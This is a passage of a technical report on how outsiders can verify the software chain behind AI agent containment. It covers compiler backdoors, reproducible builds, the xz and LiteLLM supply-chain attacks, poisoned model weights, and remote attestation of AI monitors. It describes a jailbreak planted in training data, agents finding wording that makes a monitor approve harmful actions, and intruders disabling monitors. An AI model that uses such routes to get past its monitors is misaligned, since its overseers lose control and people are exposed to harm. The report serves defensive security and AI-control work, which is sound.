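Cedar's proofs and tests apply to source code that anyone can read. But the program that stops an agent from deleting a database is a compiled one, running on a company's server with that company's settings. To rely on the published code, an outsider has to trace it through several steps to the running service. In the coding-agent example, the software company is an outsider to the libraries it downloads, and its customers are outsiders to nearly every part of the system.

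| Link | What an outsider can check | What the outsider takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | What the code does, and who changed it | That somebody would notice a carefully hidden flaw |
| Dependencies | Which versions the project uses, and whether the downloaded files are the expected ones | The maintainers of every library |
| Compiler | Whether it matches its own source, using a second compiler | That nobody sabotaged both compilers in the same way |
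| Binary | Whether a fresh build from the source gives an identical file | The publisher's build machines, if a fresh build fails or differs |
| Deployed image | Whether a downloaded copy matches the published one | That the provider runs that copy |
| Configuration | The default settings | The settings in force |

### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a running program can do something other than what its source code describes, even after someone recompiles everything from clean source. People who inspect source code usually assume that the two match. Thompson's example was the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need an old compiler to build a new one.

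Thompson began with programs that print an exact copy of their own source. These programs can carry any amount of extra material and reproduce that too. He then showed that a compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer states once in the source that the symbol means character 11, and recompiles. The new binary contains the number, so the programmer can delete it from the source and later versions will still contain it.

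Thompson combined these ideas into an attack. He changed the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, the compiled program would also accept a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes into the new binary whenever it compiled itself. He could then restore the original source, and the backdoor would survive every recompilation without appearing in any source file.

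Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find. His argument shows that the attack is possible but doesn't show that it is common. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson did use it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

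### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler describes a test for sabotaged compilers, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The tester needs the suspect compiler, A, its published source, and a second compiler, T, that can compile that source.

1. Compile A's source with A, and check that the result is identical to A. This is a control, to make sure that the compiler can regenerate itself. A sabotaged compiler could pass.
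2. Compile A's source with T. The result will usually differ from A, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as A's source describes.
3. Use the binary from step 2 to compile A's source again.
4. Compare the new binary with A, bit by bit.

If A is faithful to its source, then A and the binary from step 2 are two translations of the same program. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, so the final file should match A. If A contains a hidden addition, the final file will lack it, unless T contains the same one. T can be slow, or even malicious if that doesn't affect the test.

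Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), gives a formal proof and applies the test to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both the original compiler and every application of the test. Each additional tester who uses a different trusted compiler, T, therefore adds confidence.

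This answers Thompson well for compilers, but a match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source contains a backdoor, so will the binary. The test also needs a suitable T. The February newsletter of Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps outsiders check binaries against source, describes one way to get a T that people can inspect. Laurent Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can build itself from readable source files using only a standard Unix shell.

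### How much software builds reproducibly

In practice, verifying most programs depends on whether someone can rebuild the published binary. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate an identical file. If an attacker has tampered with the publisher's build server, an independent rebuild will differ from the published file. Builds usually fail to be reproducible mainly because timestamps and folder names end up inside the file.

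Debian, a Linux distribution, has made the most visible progress toward reproducible builds. In its first mass rebuild, in 2013, 24% of packages were reproducible, according to the blog post *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). By May 2026, the figure for the coming release was 97.2% on ordinary PC and server processors, according to Levsen's *reproduce.debian.net* (2026). In *bits from the release team* (2026), Debian's release managers announced that they had begun blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible. They can still grant exceptions.

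Software that agents depend on does much worse. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tried to rebuild popular releases from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, used the recipes (Dockerfiles) in public GitHub projects to build container images, the bundles of files from which companies start containers.

| Software | Test | Result | Source |
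|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's coming release | Rebuild the packages that Debian distributes | 97.2% identical | Levsen |
| Nix packages | Monitor more than 80,000 packages | Over 90% reproducible | Reproducible Builds |
| Android apps on F-Droid | Rebuild 18,904 app versions that had matched when published | 83% built, and 94% of those were identical | Reproducible Builds |
| Python releases without compiled parts | Rebuild 10,449 releases with each of two tools | 68.0% and 56.5% built, and 15.4% and 19.1% of those were identical | Dietrich and White |
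| GitHub projects with a Dockerfile | Build an image twice for each of 2,000 projects | 56.1% built; 2.7% of those were identical, or 21.3% with hardened build settings | Solarin |

Debian controls its build machines and can require changes, whereas PyPI accepts packages from anywhere. Dietrich and White studied Python releases using two build tools, and with either tool only about one in ten releases yielded an identical file. They excluded 1,731 releases with compiled parts, which neither tool builds.

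Most of the mismatches are probably harmless, but without a tool to filter them out, a malicious change would be very hard to find among thousands of innocent ones. Dietrich and White traced most of the variation to metadata, such as the version of the packaging tool, and wrote a program that ignores a defined list of such differences. By its rules, 60.2% and 78.9% of rebuilds were equivalent to the published release, counting only rebuilds shown to have started from the same source. That is a large improvement, but a verifier who uses the program has to trust its rules about what to ignore.

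Releases also become harder to check as they age. Only about 78% of the F-Droid apps could still be reproduced, mostly because libraries needed for the build had disappeared. A company that waits for an incident before rebuilding its policy engine may no longer be able to reproduce it.

Somebody also has to do the rebuilding. Levsen counted five or six servers that rebuild Debian packages, and asked his audience to set up more so that they wouldn't have to put all their trust in him.

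Container reproducibility has been poor but is improving. Solarin rebuilt the official image for the Go programming language from its own recipe, and two of the five layers differed because of timestamps and other metadata. In April 2026, Reproducible Builds reported that Arch Linux, another distribution, had released a fully reproducible image. Its developers had to remove the package manager's keys to achieve this, so users must restore them before the image can install software. In June, kpcyrd announced in *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* (2026) that all the packages in a basic Debian container had become reproducible.

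### Signed provenance and public logs

When a rebuild fails, an outsider may still be able to consult the file's build provenance, a signed record of the build service and source version used to produce it. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how well a build process protects such records, and Sigstore is a common system for signing them. PyPI began accepting Sigstore-signed records in October 2024. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers*, more than a quarter of uploads to PyPI now use trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a package from a named build workflow instead of anyone who holds a long-lived key.

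Provenance shifts trust from the person who uploads a package to the service that builds it. Most of these workflows run on GitHub Actions, where a workflow can refer to outside components by labels that their owners can later move to different code. A provenance record can also be accurate but misleading, because the source it points to may not reproduce the released package. Dietrich and White found that the signed record for version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun pointed to the source as it stood when the release process began. The process then updated the version number, so a rebuild from the recorded source produced version 1.5.1.

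A transparency log is a public list that anyone can inspect and that its operator can only add to. Go's Checksum Database records a fingerprint, or hash, of each published version of a library. If an author later changes a published version, users' tools will detect it. This makes it difficult to give one customer a different copy, but the log can also contain malicious libraries.

### The xz backdoor

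A 2024 attack on xz, a compression library in many Linux systems, showed how far openness helps. An attacker using the name Jia Tan did good work on the library for over two years and became a maintainer, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The attacker then added a backdoor to version 5.6.0, released in late February, and version 5.6.1, released on March 9, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reported.

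The backdoor affected SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers. SSH doesn't use xz directly, but several distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library. An engineer listing the components that protect a server's login would probably have left xz out.

Freund (2024) disclosed the backdoor on March 29, about five weeks after the first bad release, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The Intercept (2024) called the discovery inadvertent. Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, had noticed logins using too much processor time on a test version of Debian, and measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Luckily, most distributions that had adopted the bad versions used them only in pre-release systems.

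Once Freund was suspicious, the project's openness let him trace the slowdown into the library and compare the released files with the public repository. Another developer, Florian Weimer, isolated the injected code. With a closed product, Freund could probably have done little more than report slow logins to the vendor.

Openness had helped much less before then. Most of the malicious material was in the public repository, disguised as test files, and nobody had objected. Another part was only in the release archives, so people reading the repository could not have seen it. Reproducible builds would not have exposed the backdoor to anyone who started from those archives, because rebuilding the same malicious source produces the same binary. Provenance might not have helped either, since Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer.

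Comparing each archive with its repository could have revealed the extra material, but this is hard to do for large numbers of packages. In July 2026 Reproducible Builds described VCAligner, a tool that matches Python releases to repository versions by their content. In a test on 2,984 packages, the usual method of relying on version labels failed for 15% of them.

### The compromise of a model gateway

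In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open source model gateway. A gateway passes an agent's requests to the company's chosen model provider, so it handles prompts and often the keys to the company's model accounts. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious releases that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies two affected versions and names Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build pipeline, as the suspected origin.

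The trusted components that failed were therefore the scanner and the credential for publishing releases. Reading LiteLLM's source code would probably not have warned anyone. A company that had carefully reviewed the gateway might never have thought about the scanner, which was also in the company's trusted computing base.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions. It put the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI ran the registry and did not receive the first user report until 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload.

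PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically. Users of the project's official container image were not affected because the image fixes the versions of its dependencies. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every dependency, and a waiting period before installing new releases. In the coding-agent example, the package mirror would be a good place to enforce both. A three-day wait would have avoided the bad LiteLLM releases, but it would not have stopped the xz backdoor. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them.

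According to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026), its maintainers checked their last 20 versions and found no signs of compromise, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the result. The project also adopted trusted publishing, which lets users notice a release that did not come through the normal workflow. Independent rebuilding is still difficult. Dietrich and White tested two tools. One could not rebuild version 1.83.13, and the other could not rebuild a preliminary version of 1.84.0, both numbered later than the compromised releases.

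### Agent components with published code

For a policy engine such as Cedar, an outsider can read the code, rerun the proofs and repeat the tests against the formal model. Cedar's production code is in Rust, and *reproducible builds in language package managers* summarises a test in which Rust's package tool produced identical packages every time. Code that runs during a Rust build can still make the compiled program vary. A company that compiles Cedar and runs it on its own machines can connect the code it has read to the program it runs, but it has to operate Cedar itself. A customer of AWS's hosted gateway never handles the running binary, so they can't compare it with a rebuild. Only something like remote attestation could let that customer check which code is running.

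Agent runtimes are harder to verify because many are Python programs inside container images, and both have poor rebuild rates. An engineer could read the 2,500 lines of code from *Bounded Agents* in a day or two, but checking its libraries and container image would take far longer.

The published part of a monitor is usually the code that calls a model and the instructions the model receives. An outsider can see which parts of the agent's activity reach the monitor, what the monitor is told to look for, and whether the agent stops or continues when the monitor fails to answer. The published code does not show how well the model judges what it reads.

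Configuration is the hardest part of a containment system for an outsider to check. The source code doesn't show which rules a company has set, and few companies are likely to publish them, partly because publishing them would show attackers which actions are allowed.

### Open weights are not open source

Developers who release a model openly usually publish its weights, the numbers that training produced. These weights are closer to a binary than to source code, though people often call such models open source.

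A company can compare hashes to confirm that it has the file the developer published and that nobody has altered it since. This is valuable for a monitor because last month's test results still apply if the weights haven't changed. With a hosted model, the provider might change the model without the company knowing.

Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoned training data leaves no obvious fingerprints in the finished model. They cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They think this suggests that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation, since the largest frontier models are much bigger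 than those tested.

They also describe a real case from 2025. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model was later trained on it, which let users get around the model's safety guardrails. The model would still have passed a hash check, because the published file was exactly the one DeepSeek had made.

Publishing the training data would let outsiders search it for planted text. But few could afford to repeat the training of a large model, and small numerical differences would usually keep them from getting identical weights. Even a perfect match would show only that the weights came from that data. Wheeler's test is useful because it leads back to source code that a person can read and understand, and a neural network has no equivalent of that code.

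Outsiders can still test how the model behaves and search the weights for suspicious patterns, but Banerjee and Aarne consider both methods underdeveloped. A backdoor may also stay inactive until the model receives a trigger that no tester has thought to try, so a test that finds no backdoor is weak evidence that none exists. In 1972, Anderson gave little weight to failed break-ins for much the same reason.

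### Whether AI reviewers change the balance

The xz backdoor sat in public code that too few people examined. AI reviewers could help by doing checks that human reviewers rarely have time for: reading every new version of every library in a company's package mirror, comparing release archives with repositories, and separating harmless rebuild differences from suspicious ones.

But attackers can use the same tools. Wheeler's dissertation warns that an adversary can run automated code scanners repeatedly until the malicious code passes. This should work against any AI reviewer the attacker can use, too. Agents could also reduce the work of maintaining a false identity like Jia Tan's, which took over two years of real contributions to establish.

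Finding a flaw also protects nobody until a maintainer accepts a fix and users install it. Debian's reproducibility work shows how long this can take even after someone has written a fix. By May 2026, the project had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs and had 262 patches pending, according to Levsen. In April, Reproducible Builds reported that one developer had updated five packages whose patches had been waiting for more than a year. Those were mostly build faults, and security flaws should get faster attention. But if AI reviewers report many more security flaws, the same maintainers will have to handle the reports.

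AI review probably helps most when a company can fix the flaws itself, as with a policy engine that its own engineers maintain. It helps less with a neglected library deep in the agent's runtime, where a published but unfixed flaw may help attackers more than anyone else.

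## Remote attestation and confidential computing

A company can read a policy engine's source code and rebuild it into an identical file but still not know which program its provider is actually running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a post introducing the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for Apple's devices, notes that researchers also generally can't check a cloud service's promise not to log certain data. A new version of the service might start logging that data by accident, and nobody outside the provider would know.

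Remote attestation lets customers check from a distance what software a machine is running, by verifying a statement signed by its hardware. Providers usually combine this with confidential computing, which runs software in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or a confidential virtual machine if it holds an entire virtual machine.

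### Checking a monitor on someone else's server

In the coding-agent example, the model provider runs the monitor that reads the agent's log. The company tested one model with one set of instructions, and its measured error rates apply only to that combination. The provider could substitute a cheaper model, or an intruder could install a program that approves everything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to release secrets only to a program that has proved its identity. Applied to the monitor, the procedure would go like this:

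1. **Root key.** The chip maker puts a secret signing key in the processor or in a separate security chip, and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise its signatures.
2. **Measured boot.** As the server starts, each stage computes a hash of the next stage before running it. The hardware combines these hashes into a measurement that later software can't rewrite. It covers the firmware, the operating system and the monitor program, and designers can extend it to the model's weights and instructions.
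3. **Signed report.** The company sends a random number. The protected environment creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the new public key. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old report. The public key ties the report to the program at the other end of the connection.
4. **Comparison.** The company checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the measurement against the value it expects.
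5. **Release.** If both match, the company's key server encrypts the key to the agent's log so that only the program in the report can recover it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The expected measurement is only a hash. It is useful if the company can trace it to source code that somebody has examined, which is why reproducible builds matter. Every software update changes the hash, so whoever maintains the list of acceptable measurements becomes part of the trusted computing base.

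Withholding the key protects the log, but it doesn't stop the agent. Containment also requires the driving program to stop unless it has an approval signed by the attested monitor. The driving program runs on rented machines too, so the company would need to attest it. Otherwise, someone who controls the hypervisor could alter it to continue without the approval.

The company can have another party examine the evidence. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* distinguishes the attester, the workload asking for access, from the verifier, an external system that assesses its evidence. The model developer Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority as the verifier for its encrypted hosting service, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere calls Intel's service independent. It is independent of Cohere, but when the server has an Intel processor, Intel both makes the chip and assesses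 the chip's evidence.

Security also depends on who runs the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the cloud provider's own key service the most convenient option, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's account could edit the access policy and decrypt the data without passing attestation. A company that runs its own key server avoids this risk, but it then has to secure the server and write the code that checks attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong.

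### Why confidential virtual machines suit agents badly

Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) had little memory and needed purpose-built software. Confidential virtual machines removed most of these limits, and several cloud providers now offer them, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.

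In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found several problems with giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine.

The most serious limitation for containment is that a confidential virtual machine keeps the cloud operator out but, by default, gives all the code inside the same level of privilege. An agent that takes over a machine it shares with the policy engine also controls the policy engine. An ordinary confidential virtual machine also protects only the main processor's memory, so prompts and model weights are exposed to the hypervisor once they reach a graphics processor (GPU), where most of a model's computation runs.

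The standard measurement is also too coarse for a user to learn which model produced an answer. It is a hash of one large machine image, but an agent's behaviour depends on a model from one company, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises the model) from another, and tools from several more. The hardware also doesn't restrict what the agent does, so a correctly attested agent can still email a customer database to a stranger.

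A confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start in the researchers' tests, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 of them on one server. The researchers also simulated 10,000 agents handling about a million requests over 12 hours. When each agent had its own confidential virtual machine, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds to start, over 22 times as long as with containers. Agents that launch other agents on demand would face this delay repeatedly.

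### What Omega adds

Bodea and colleagues built Omega, which runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to divide that machine into three layers.

The most privileged layer holds a small program that controls memory permissions and records measurements. This program is called a trusted monitor, but it is unrelated to the AI monitors that read logs. The second layer manages storage and the GPU, and contains an orchestrator that launches agents and checks their requests. The agents run in the third layer, alongside the service that runs the language model, and cannot access the memory of the two more privileged layers.

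Agents have no direct access to the network. When an agent tries to call a tool or contact another agent, the orchestrator checks the request against a policy, which can limit the tools, their arguments and the number of calls, or require the user's confirmation. The orchestrator is therefore a reference monitor, and it is better protected than usual because neither the agent nor the cloud operator should be able to alter it.

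Omega extends the protection to the GPU through Nvidia's confidential computing mode, with an encrypted channel between the CPU and GPU. It also keeps an encrypted log of each agent's actions. A counter in every entry shows whether the storage provider has replaced the log with an older copy.

Omega uses a method called differential attestation to avoid measuring everything for every task. It measures the platform once and each model or agent when it first loads. For each task, it adds only the new items, such as the user's input, the policy and the result. The user receives a report connecting the answer to the exact model, agent code and policy used to produce it. Omega's researchers used Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, to show that a user who accepts this report has a result from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the chips' own attestation works.

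Omega's trusted computing base consists of the confidential computing hardware and Omega's own runtime. It leaves out the cloud provider's hypervisor and management plane. That would be a big change for the software company in the example, whose policy engine currently depends on both.

The remaining trusted computing base is large. The prototype builds its second layer on Linux and writes the orchestrator in Python, and both are far larger than what Anderson would have considered small enough to check completely. Omega also assumes that a component will behave according to its measurement once it has passed validation, and doesn't try to defend against a later compromise. The paper lists model attestation as the defence against a backdoored model, but attestation would catch only the substitution of a sabotaged model, not a backdoor in the original developer's weights.

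**What it costs.** The researchers compared Omega with three more ordinary ways of running agents:

| Measure | Against one confidential virtual machine per agent | Against one ordinary virtual machine per agent | Against one container per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start an agent | 181 times faster | 65 times faster | 3.3 times slower |
| Peak memory | 10.6 times less | 5.7 times less | 1.54 GiB more in total |
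| Time per turn of a web task | 5% to 20% less | 7% more | 36% more |

Bodea and colleagues write that Omega matches the performance of deployments without confidential computing. That seems generous given the 36% gap with containers, which many companies use. The comparison also leaves out the time spent computing measurements. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, though Omega can reuse many of these results. Checking a request against the policy took about 40 milliseconds, while the model took 1.67 seconds to respond.

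Five kinds of attack on agents succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one. One of the five changes the details of a task the user requested, and the defence against it was to ask the user for confirmation. The researchers wrote each policy for an attack they already knew about, so the results show that the engine enforces its rules but are weak evidence about attacks for which nobody has written a rule.

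The main reservation is that the prototype did not implement the isolation between privilege levels. The researchers also ran the evaluation without trusted boot. They estimated from a separate timing test that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to task time, which is plausible. But this isolation is the barrier between an agent and the software guarding it, the part that matters most for containment, and the tests included no attacks on it.

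### Systems that companies have built or proposed

Combining these components has taken a lot of engineering. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford University group's prototype for private chat between a laptop and a cloud model. The prototype's AMD processor and Nvidia GPU both supported confidential computing, but the group found no off-the-shelf code for protecting the whole path between the user and the model, so it wrote its own protocol.

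Apple has gone furthest in deploying such a system with Private Cloud Compute, which began in 2024 on servers with Apple's own chips. According to Converge Digest, each server presents an attestation, and the user's device can check the software measurements against a public log. A provider would therefore have to publish evidence of any special version of the software it ran for one customer.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that some requests would run on Google's cloud, using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Omega relies on confidential computing to keep the host software out of its trusted computing base, whereas Apple includes every component, from firmware and the host operating system to the application, and wants all of them open to inspection. Apple gives side-channel attacks as one reason not to rely on confidential computing alone. Publishing more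 code takes more work, but Apple's approach seems safer because its protection does not depend entirely on one hardware barrier.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the system, to guard against supply chain tampering. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation has to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who obtained one vendor's key should still fail the other check. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's contribution, which includes its Titan security chip and an open source host stack developed with Apple.

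Apple announced the system before it was complete, saying the protections would build up gradually during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide would come later in the year. Apple also remains a trusted party, since its devices accept only software it has approved and somebody has to set up the servers correctly. Attestation can't cover all of that, and Apple has commissioned outside audits of its controls over the provisioning system.

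Google's Private AI Compute relied more heavily on auditors at first. Google wrote that an external auditor had validated the design of the initial release, and that Google planned further attestation and transparency mechanisms to allow deeper independent checks. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service and noted that its coverage of a few components, including parts of the attestation, was limited. An audit can examine things that no hash captures, such as staff procedures, but it describes the system only at the time of the audit. With attestation, a customer can request fresh evidence for every connection.

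Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that keeps most of the software that changes often outside the trusted computing base. A small loader program decrypts prompts and model weights, passes them to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) and encrypts the results. It runs only accelerator programs that Anthropic's build server has signed after review by several engineers. A key server releases decryption keys after checking a measurement of the loader. Anthropic could therefore update the rest of its inference software often without weakening the protection.

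The design leaves the cloud provider in the trusted computing base. Anthropic says the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator aren't yet well established, so it relies on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. It calls the work an early sketch and doesn't promise a product.

Anthropic suggests that the loader might one day require a safety classifier's signature before it runs the model. If each request needed its own signature, an intruder who had switched off the monitor could not keep the agent working, because the model would produce no further actions. The company using the agent would still rely on the classifier being accurate.

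| System | Status | What a customer or researcher can check | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Research prototype | The platform, model, agent and policy behind each result | AMD and Nvidia hardware; Omega's runtime |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Preview in summer 2026 | Server software, against published binaries | Apple's approval of software; hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google |
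| Cohere's encrypted hosting | Commercial service | Open source build pipeline and containers; attestation of the virtual machine | Chip makers, including some closed firmware |
| Anthropic's loader | Early research | Nothing directly yet; Anthropic is exploring key servers that other parties run | Anthropic's code review; compute providers' hypervisors and buildings |

Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere and the cloud provider among the parties that customers don't need to trust. But it also says that some low-level firmware and virtual-device components are closed source, so customers can confirm the firmware's hash but can't find out what the firmware does.

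### What a valid report leaves open

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation shows that the intended software is running, not that the software is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that a researcher had earned a $150,000 bounty for a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute that let him divert data linked to users' AI requests.

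Attestation describes only how a program started. According to ACM Queue, the hardware authenticates "initial" configurations. An AI monitor then reads text written by a possibly hostile agent. If the agent finds wording that makes the monitor approve a harmful action, the measurement is still correct, because the monitor's weights and instructions have not changed since the company tested them.

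The provider can always cut the machine's power or network, and Omega does not try to prevent this. The driving program therefore has to stop the agent whenever the monitor fails to respond, however good the monitor's attestation is.

**Side channels.** A program can reveal information through its timing, power use or memory access pattern even when nobody can read its memory. Omega treats these attacks as out of scope. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that accelerators without built-in confidential computing add to the problem, because data travels to them unencrypted. The workaround is to treat the accelerator as an extension of the protected processor, which they describe as "not airtight". In the coding example, side channels mainly threaten the secrecy of the source code. They could also weaken the monitor if an attacker learned enough about its instructions to find gaps in them.

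**Physical access and the root keys.** The cloud provider has physical access to the machine, and remote attestation depends on a key inside a chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the service provider has to guarantee that this key has not leaked and that the hardware measures software correctly. Customers cannot test either guarantee.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which requires physical access to the server. They recovered secrets that Intel and AMD hardware was supposed to protect, including keys that Intel's attestation reports rely on. Anyone with these keys could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI workloads on GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not meant to cover physical attacks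 of this kind.

The vendors' reply is consistent with how they define the technology, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they won't have to trust the provider. After these findings, it is reasonable to rely on attestation against a remote intruder or an administrator who never touches the hardware, but much less so against the provider as an organisation. An attacker can also use a stolen key outside the building it came from, unless the verifier has a record of which machines should be responding. Apple's ledger and its second root of trust should both help with that. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, aims to explain the risks that remain for users even when providers follow all of its guidelines.

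Attestation depends on digital signatures and key exchange, and Omega explicitly assumes that standard cryptography is secure. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

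The announcement doesn't show that anyone can forge an attestation report or that the technology is broken. But it gives customers a reason to ask vendors which signature schemes their chips use and when the chips will support the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Chips may take longer, because a manufacturer can't always change a root key or the code that uses it after selling the hardware.

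### Checking without trusting the chip

Customers could avoid relying on a chip maker's key if the provider proved mathematically that a particular model produced an output. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the model, but MIRI notes that generating one slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, proposes a different approach for two rival states that have agreed to limits on AI. Each has hackers as good as any in the world, and neither is willing to trust the other's chips. Cankaya doubts that inspection could establish whether a chip is safe to trust, since researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering its layout. His design therefore has no digital component that both states must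 trust.

Suppose one state, the prover, runs a data centre that the other, the verifier, wants to check.

1. Simple devices called network taps sit on the links to the prover's AI servers and compute hashes of all the traffic. The taps are not programmable, and only the hashes leave the building.
2. The prover keeps the original data. It recomputes the hashes from its own copy to make sure that the verifier's taps have sent out nothing else.
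3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to put the matching data into an isolated checking room inside its own facility.
4. In that room, each side uses its own computers to rerun the AI work that the prover says it did. They check that the results match the recorded traffic and look for breaches of the agreement.
5. A verdict leaves the room only if both sides' computers agree on it. It passes through equipment that removes any message hidden in the timing or the light signal.

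Each side wants its own trusted hardware to be as small as possible. Fast, complicated processors rerun the models, while minimal devices handle the jobs security depends on, such as comparing hashes and controlling what information leaves. The parts that both sides have to inspect are optical and contain no logic. A fibre splitter, for instance, copies a signal using two fused strands of glass, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

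This removes the chip maker's key from the trusted computing base but adds people back to it. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras and inspectors will protect the wiring, and expects this to be necessary for the foreseeable future. He leaves open how the parties should respond to a mismatch, which could come from cheating or a random memory error. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these are targets for a system that nobody has built.

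*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares network taps with security features built into AI chips. The built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but states might have to replace insecure chips to use them. Network taps could work with existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around either one until there is much more research and testing. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology.

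The low-trust design also detects violations after they happen. Cankaya argues that random checks are enough because a state that wants to cheat secretly must avoid being caught even once. The risk of being caught later might not deter an AI agent that could do all the harm it intended in one action. Containment therefore needs a policy engine or monitor that blocks actions as they occur, and later checks can only supplement it.

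The software company could still use the idea on a small scale by recording the monitor's inputs and verdicts, then rerunning a random sample on hardware from a different vendor. This would reveal a substituted monitor without relying on any chip's signature. The company would need a copy of the monitor's weights, which rules out most closed models, and the two machines would have to produce identical outputs. Cankaya cites work that achieved this across several Nvidia GPUs by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but it is likely to be harder across different manufacturers' chips.

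## Operators' accounts of the runtimes that hold agents

Customers who can't attest a runtime have to rely largely on what its operator writes about it. In May 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how it contains agents based on its Claude models, including several failures. In their documentation, cloud providers write less about failures but explain more clearly which jobs they leave to the customer. How far customers can rely on these accounts depends partly on the isolation layer described, because each kind of layer shares something different with the host machine.

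### What each isolation layer shares with its host

A program uses system calls to ask the kernel for files, memory or network access. If the kernel mishandles a call, the program may gain control of the whole machine. Isolation layers differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's calls.

An ordinary container uses the host's kernel. Linux can restrict which system calls the container makes, but the same kernel enforces the restriction and handles the calls it allows. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, explain that tighter restrictions improve security but break programs. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of the Ubuntu distribution needs 224.

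Sandboxes built into an operating system, such as Seatbelt on macOS, also share the host's kernel. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a virtual machine sandbox for coding agents on Macs, argues for giving the agent a separate kernel. But it leaves open whether Seatbelt is weaker than a virtual machine, since that depends on the threat model.

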